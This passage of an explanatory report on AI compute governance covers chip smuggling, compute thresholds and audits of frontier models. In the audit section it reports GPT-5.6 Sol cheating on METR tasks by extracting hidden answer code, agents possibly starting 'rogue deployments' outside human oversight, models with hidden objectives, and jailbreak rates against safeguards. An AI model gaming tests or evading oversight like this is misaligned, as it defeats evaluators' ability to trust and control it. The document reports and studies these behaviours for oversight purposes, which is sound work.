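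The researchers made two estimates and blended them. The first counted chips leaving legitimate channels. Indictments and news investigations alleged the smuggling of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced that figure because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that 10 to 80 percent is detected, with a median of 25 percent. This assumption was a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

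The second method starts from the black market inside China. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, so the researchers multiplied a range for the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for how many chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). They then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave an estimate of 700,000 chips.

Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents under the first method, and neither allegation has gone to trial. Prosecutors say Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, ran a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. Journalists found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's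 sites.

Other estimates are similar, though not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk figure started from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's second method also drew on CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate sources. Customs records are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

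Smugglers get many chips past the controls, but the controls still seem to have some effect. Even with smuggled chips included, China has about 10 percent of the compute acquired worldwide since 2022, compared with 72 percent for the United States, according to Epoch AI's customs analysis. Chinese buyers also pay more for smuggled chips, which can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

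### Checking where a chip is

A government could enforce export controls much more easily if it could locate chips after their sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and one of the three measures behind the defence bill, would require a way to locate them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of data centres, statements by the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips.

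Owners' statements cost little to collect, but they are reliable only if the owners are honest. Inspections are better, but smugglers can prepare for them. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits. Counting the machines isn't enough, so an inspector would have to check their serial numbers or make them perform a calculation.

The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal could have gone further and back in that time, and this rules out China. A slow reply proves less, since the network may just be congested. The method also can't show who is using the chip, so it would not have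 detected the Chinese engineers in Malaysia.

The chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Even if Foster is right, the method would help little with older chips that can't sign a reply.

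### Enforcing rules by withholding compute

A government that knows who is training a model could order cloud companies to cut off a developer that breaks the rules. It would need the legal power to do so and the cloud companies' compliance, but no new technology. How well this works depends on how quickly the developer could move elsewhere. A company that trains on 100,000 chips can't easily find another 100,000, and if the four or five largest cloud companies all refused to serve it, it would probably have to stop training.

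Cutting a developer off from its cloud provider would also shut down any customer services it runs there. A government might hesitate to do that if hospitals and banks depend on the developer's model. It would be easier to refuse the extra chips for the next training run and leave existing services running.

Sastry and his co-authors also discuss building enforcement into the hardware. For example, a chip could refuse to connect to more than a certain number of others, which would make it useless for large training runs but fine for smaller jobs. A large run could also require digital approval from several parties, so that no company could start one alone. They present these as ideas to explore, and disagree about which would be desirable. If chips had a remote off switch, it would be an attractive target for hackers and hostile states.

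### Could inspectors verify an international agreement?

If two rival governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models or military work.

Each side would first declare its data centres and chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' records, satellite images and power use. Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting sites with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors that measure how much data passes between chips. Large training runs keep thousands of chips in constant communication, so inspectors could use the traffic pattern to tell a large run from many small jobs without seeing the data itself. For the most sensitive work, the two sides could jointly build and guard a neutral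 data centre.

Existing methods can do part of this. The board thinks inspectors can already verify, or could soon verify, how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and whether the developer followed a testing procedure. Some recent chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program they have both checked without showing each other their data. But the board warns that this protection probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state. The proposed meters also don't show what the chips are calculating, so a developer might disguise a forbidden run as permitted work.

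Experts disagree about whether verification hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimates the board collected were that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic view was that it is impossible. Even if the hardware works, replacing or refitting enough of the world's chips would take years.

Undeclared chips may be a harder problem. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, thirteen times as many as a site would need to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. Smugglers have scattered those chips among many buyers, and moving enough of them into one building would leave traces. But if analysts can't say within a million how many chips a country has, a treaty partner can't be confident that 100,000 aren't in a hidden site. Counting new chips from the factory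 onward would reduce this uncertainty over time, because the world's new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months and old uncounted chips will soon be a small part of the total.

### Secrets, rivals and conflicts of interest

Any system that monitors compute collects valuable information. A competitor could learn a lot from the size and timing of a developer's training runs, and a foreign military from the location of its data centres. Sastry and his co-authors also worry about personal privacy and about whoever controls the chips having too much power. They would exempt small-scale computing and review the controls regularly. The exemption would cover most ordinary users, since few need thousands of linked AI chips, but it would also miss a small specialised model with a dangerous ability.

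The controls could also become less effective if they encourage China to build its own supply chain. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the Chinese government's objections to the three measures in Congress. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, forecast that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, would increase its advanced production from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If Chinese companies stopped needing American chips, the United States would lose most of its leverage over them.

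China has not yet built a rival supply chain for AI chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China also struggles to make enough high-bandwidth memory. Selling China more chips probably would not stop it from building its own supply chain, given that it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had allowed sales again. Controls on chipmaking equipment are more likely to slow a rival supply chain than controls on finished chips, which mostly give Chinese buyers a reason to choose Huawei.

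For American developers, the main weakness is that the companies best placed to enforce a rule have a stake in the outcome. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and rents it computing power. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. A cloud company that reported or cut off one of these developers would lose a huge customer and reduce the value of its own investment. Google would also have a reason to apply the rules strictly, because doing so could delay a competitor's model, and it would learn from the reports what that competitor was training.

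A bank that checks for money laundering also loses business when it turns a customer away, so governments fine banks that don't report suspected laundering. Fines could work for cloud companies too if their duty were simple, such as telling a regulator how many chips a customer used and for how long, without deciding whether a training run looks dangerous. The regulator would decide that and keep the information from competitors. It would still need its own inspectors for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which train models in data centres they own.

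## Do compute thresholds still pick out the most dangerous models?

Most laws on frontier AI use a compute threshold to decide which training runs deserve regulators' attention. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for such a threshold to work. Training an advanced model must require a large, monitored cluster of chips, and any model below the threshold must be safe enough to leave alone. Frontier training still takes so many chips that governments could largely meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet.

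### Estimating training compute

For a language model that uses all of its weights on every piece of text, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under 10²⁶.

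Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters to process each token, while dense models use all of them. For a sparse model, *P* should be the number of active parameters, which are those used for a given token. If the model above used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same data would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth as much.

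A developer can also work out the figure from its hardware, as in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Estimating a model's compute is harder for outsiders, because developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). When Epoch AI lacks those figures, it often infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵, so with an error of that size the true figure could be above or below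 10²⁶.

### The legal lines and the models above them

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. US state laws on frontier AI set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. In California, most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

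Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries and goes up to about mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate.

There are only forecasts of how many models exceed each threshold today. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and over 200 by 2030. It counts a base model and all its later versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

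Neither the threshold of 10²⁶ operations nor the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ marks the frontier any longer. The New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent of its top speed, it could pass the EU's threshold in ten hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

### What counts as training

The formula estimates the compute for a single pass through the training data, but developers do a lot of other computing to make a model. Whether a model near the threshold is covered can depend on which of this other computing the law counts.

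Later training stages can now determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold. When legislators first proposed thresholds, experts assumed that pre-training took about 99 percent of the compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's threshold includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If post-training made up 1 percent of the total for the dense model above, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold. At 10 percent, it would be 1.07 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

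Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The European Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate such data, including data it throws away, unless the data is public. Suppose the sparse model, trained with 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, learned partly from 1 trillion tokens that its developer picked from 10 trillion generated by a similar model. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so generating all 10 trillion tokens would take 8 × 10²³ operations and bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold. Counting only the tokens the developer kept would put the total under 9.7 × 10²⁴.

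Failed runs are more contentious. Training often crashes partway, and the developer restarts from a saved copy. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests excluding work lost in a crash. The Commission expressly excludes safety tests and exploratory research that only produces lessons for the staff.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly all the resources a developer uses on a project, including those used on versions it discards. A developer that trains five models and releases the best has used all five to find it. They would exempt most resources that other people give away, as well as work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the count doesn't discourage safety testing. They would also require an itemised report that a regulator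 could audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions. The broader count seems closer to the effort behind a model, although some research contributes to several models and can't be divided exactly among them.

The EU also has to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's test, the company becomes responsible if the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the dense model, that threshold is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly a tenth of the dense model's usual threshold.

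The Commission uses a relative test because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the test. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the test excludes nearly all fine-tuning. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

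Ball and Ramakrishnan list even harder questions, such as how to count a model that keeps learning while customers use it. They warn that states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another.

### The dispute over thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made an influential case for thresholds in 2024. They argue, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that it "can be measured early in the AI lifecycle", and that outsiders can verify it. Matteo Pistillo and his co-authors add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a high threshold spares small companies and universities, because training at that scale costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips.

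Timing is probably the best of these arguments. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, but a developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will take. A regulator can also obtain this figure with little effort.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued against compute thresholds in the same year. She thinks the link between a model's compute and its danger is too unclear, and changes too fast, for a number fixed in law. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, she calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

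Compute thresholds aren't based on evidence about danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for an international treaty. Four set a level above which training would be illegal, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. The other four give no number.

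The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Pistillo and his co-authors want a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, with a way to update it. Missing a dangerous model would do much more damage than flagging a harmless one, which the scrutiny would clear.

### Why the measure misses capable models

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute as researchers find better methods. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, and a model first reached it in 2024 with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2026 a developer could reach it with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore protects against a given ability for only a limited time, even if legislators chose it perfectly.

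This happened quickly with OpenAI's small "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and that o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects a few months later. Epoch AI thinks training each small model probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put both below even the EU's threshold. Coding is the skill most relevant to hacking, though being good at it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

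These models owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Both the EU and California count this compute, but they count every operation equally, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add more ability than one spent on pre-training. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability.

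A model can also do better if it gets more compute during inference, when it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing thresholds counts inference compute. If an agent built on the dense model writes 100 million tokens while working on one hard problem, it uses 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a millionth of the training compute, but it may let the agent solve a problem that it couldn't solve with a short answer.

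Extra computation when a model answers can replace some training, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that reasoning was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Long reasoning helps much more with mathematics than with recalling a fact, so neither estimate applies to all tasks.

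*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of what a model can do, but it is hard to decide which inference to count. If the dense model produced a trillion tokens a day for its customers, its inference compute would equal its training compute after 120 days, so a running total would mostly measure popularity. A limit on the compute used for a single task would track the risk more closely, but the developer often can't know in advance how much compute its customers will use.

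Distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also weakens the link between a model's ability and its counted compute. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. If the sparse model learned from the dense one, its developer would count the operations the dense model used to write private training examples, but not the 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the dense model. Casper and colleagues would count both sets of operations if one developer had trained both models. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without including the cost of R1, a stronger model that V3 learned from. However, counting all the larger model's training compute would treat every small model that learned from it as large, however little it had learned.

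Together, these changes make training compute a poor way to rank models by danger, though it still identifies the largest developers fairly well. When OpenAI released o3-mini, its bigger models were well above the EU's compute threshold. The models most likely to escape all scrutiny come from companies that have never trained a large model.

### Raising the line

France and Germany want the EU to raise its compute threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio support revising it (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change,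 although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's AI law every year (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

A higher compute threshold would free regulators from examining dozens of unremarkable models but miss more of the small, capable ones, and a lower threshold would do the opposite. The EU reduces both errors by allowing exceptions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Each exception requires officials to study a particular model, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

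### Revenue, research spending and capability

Legislators have three main alternatives to training compute.

| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Large new models, whoever trains them | Small models with strong abilities, and gains from inference |
| Revenue | After a year of sales | Companies that can afford to comply | Well-funded companies that sell little |
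| Research spending | From a company's accounts or plans | Everything a large developer does, including small models and internal systems | Dangerous models from cheaper developers |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |

Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test protects start-ups from rules written for large companies. But revenue has little to do with risk. A company could raise $5 billion from investors and train a frontier model without having had any revenue in the previous year. California's large-developer duties wouldn't apply to it, however much compute it had used. A revenue test also can't work alone, because it would cover supermarket chains, so California combines it with a compute test.

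Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The ARCH Act also applies to companies, but it identifies them by their largest training run.

Their rule would cover o3-mini because OpenAI made it, so no one would have to estimate its compute. It could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as weak protection of a secret training method or hundreds of small models working together inside the company. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

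One objection to a spending threshold is that a developer could split its spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that with so few frontier developers, such splitting would be obvious. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But the dollar amount may need updating sooner than they expect. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion on compute and infrastructure in less than two weeks, so a $1 billion threshold would now cover companies far smaller than the leaders. Still, a legislator can understand a dollar figure and change it without settling what counts as training.

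The more serious objection is that companies with smaller budgets may eventually build models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A rule based on spending would not cover those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, though they think the leading companies would need special rules even then.

A capability test addresses danger most directly because it measures what a model can do. It would cover only models with dangerous abilities, whatever their size. But the regulator can't apply it until there is something to test, and some risks arise during training. Experts also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. And if duties began only when a developer found a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider that incentive especially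 harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

Another weakness of the EU's version is that it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to rise over time. A model that could help a novice build a weapon might no longer qualify once other models improved, even though it would be just as dangerous. A test for a specific ability, such as breaking into a defended network unaided, would not have this problem.

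The way legislators combine triggers affects which companies a law covers. California requires both high compute and high revenue for most of its duties, so a company that falls below either threshold escapes them. Casper and colleagues would let either high compute or high development cost trigger the rules, which covers more companies and makes an error in one figure less important. A broad rule like this suits duties that take little effort, such as telling a regulator about a planned training run. For more demanding duties, a spending test could identify the companies, and a capability test could identify which of their models need the strictest controls. Someone other than the developer should also run the capability test, because otherwise the developer would decide how strictly the law treats it.

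## What does a capacity audit examine, and what can it show?

An audit usually starts from a developer's claim about its model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI released three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, along with a system card, the safety report that developers publish with a new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI also said its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. To check the classifications, an auditor has to test what the models can do. Checking the claim about safeguards also requires attacking them and looking at how the company runs them.

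The auditor also needs to know what the categories mean. "High" and the level above it, "Critical", come from OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. A word like "many" leaves room for judgment, so two competent auditors could test the same model and disagree about its category.

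### What the auditor can see

An auditor with the least access can only send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. Outside evaluators of frontier models often get somewhat more access. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning text, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

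Much of the evidence may still come from the company. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and it called the assessment preliminary.

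Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors see incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and records of how the company uses its computing power. Auditors can use the compute records to spot a large training run that the company hasn't mentioned.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to find out how much access helps. They trained small neural networks to do the auditor's job, varying each network's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the audited model. More queries and a larger network helped more than access to the model's internals in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in the model's response to a different input. It also helped detect lies by four large language models, although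 a single layer of internal signals gave most of the benefit.

Most of the audited models were tiny, so the exact figures won't apply to frontier systems. But it makes sense that deception is harder to catch from outside than an honest mistake. Goyal and her co-authors cite an exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query it. Only the first team discovered that the model had a hidden objective.

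Developers resist deeper access because an auditor could leak trade secrets or the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or inside a secure computing environment, where they can test the model without copying it or revealing the tests to the developer. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside normal service.

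### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The cheapest test to run is a set of questions whose answers an expert or a program can mark. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent of them correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

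Evaluators use sets of hacking problems in a similar way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges built around real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Because every model faces the same problems, the results are good for comparing models, but they are a poorer guide to how much damage someone could do with one.

Researchers measure how much a model helps people by running an uplift trial, in which some people work with the model and others work without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either leading AI models or only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and about 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the whole sequence, a difference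 that could easily be due to chance.

So models of o3's generation could outscore virologists on written tests without clearly helping novices in the laboratory, but the trial doesn't show that they were no help. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models are also more than a year old. An uplift trial comes closest to answering the question a government cares about, but it takes months, and developers may have replaced the models by the time the results are available.

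A third approach is to give an AI agent a long task and leave it to work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how models perform on software tasks, which METR grades by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take that person four hours.

This measure is becoming less reliable for the strongest models. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few results can greatly change a strong model's estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. R&D World reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than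 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### The Zero Energy test

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology, because evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network without endangering anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one.

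Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

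Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI's only instruction was to gain control of the research section by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

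*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because it succeeded in 12 of 12 independent runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate on the test network is at least 78 percent.

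Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't measure what the public can do with the released versions. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems to investigate and respond to alarms. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines' security updates dated from before September 2026.

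A setup error also helped the models. A misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage and still failed, so the difference between the old and new models is stronger evidence than the breach of Zero Energy alone.

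Other conditions may have made the attack harder. Intruders often benefit from real users they can trick and old machines that have been forgotten, and Zero Energy has neither. AISI adds that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could have improved the results.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical. The results fit the part of OpenAI's definition about carrying out new attacks on well-defended targets when given a broad goal. They are weaker evidence that the models can find unknown flaws in many real critical systems, because AISI tested the models on one simulated company.

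### Tests of safeguards

Testing a model without its safeguards shows roughly what could happen if someone stole the weights or got past the safeguards. An auditor has to attack the safeguards to learn how likely someone is to get past them.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

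Real attempts aren't independent, and refusal is only one layer of protection. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so an attacker might lose access before the tenth attempt. An auditor would therefore have to test the layers together, including how quickly the company notices an attack and what it does next. The auditor should also invent new attacks, because a developer can train its model to resist known ones.

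### Security, internal use and decisions

Even a thorough test of one model can give the wrong impression of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it were the whole. A developer might control its flagship product well while its staff use an internal version with broader permissions and weaker monitoring. It might also defend its public interface well but leave the weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

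Auditors can't check most of this from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. They would examine whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its own AI agents, whether those agents can bypass their restrictions, and whether the models deceive people or cheat during development. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

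The two trials of this approach so far were small. One was the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system. The other followed the Hugging Face breach, when three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An inquiry that narrow can establish some facts about one incident, but not whether OpenAI's controls are sound in general.

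For METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face breach in July was at least close to what METR had described.

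Auditors also examine how a company makes decisions. They can compare its written rules with release checklists, meeting minutes and records of staff concerns, and ask employees what happened in practice. If the rules require a safety committee to approve each release, an auditor can check whether the committee saw the test results in time to object.

### Internal audit

A developer can also audit itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies already have such departments.

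Internal auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, and the company's governance. Tests of the models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release, and their results go out of date fastest because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Reviews of access controls, logging and incident response stay valid for longer, and experienced IT auditors can do much of the work. Governance reviews cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest because a company changes its committees less often than its models.

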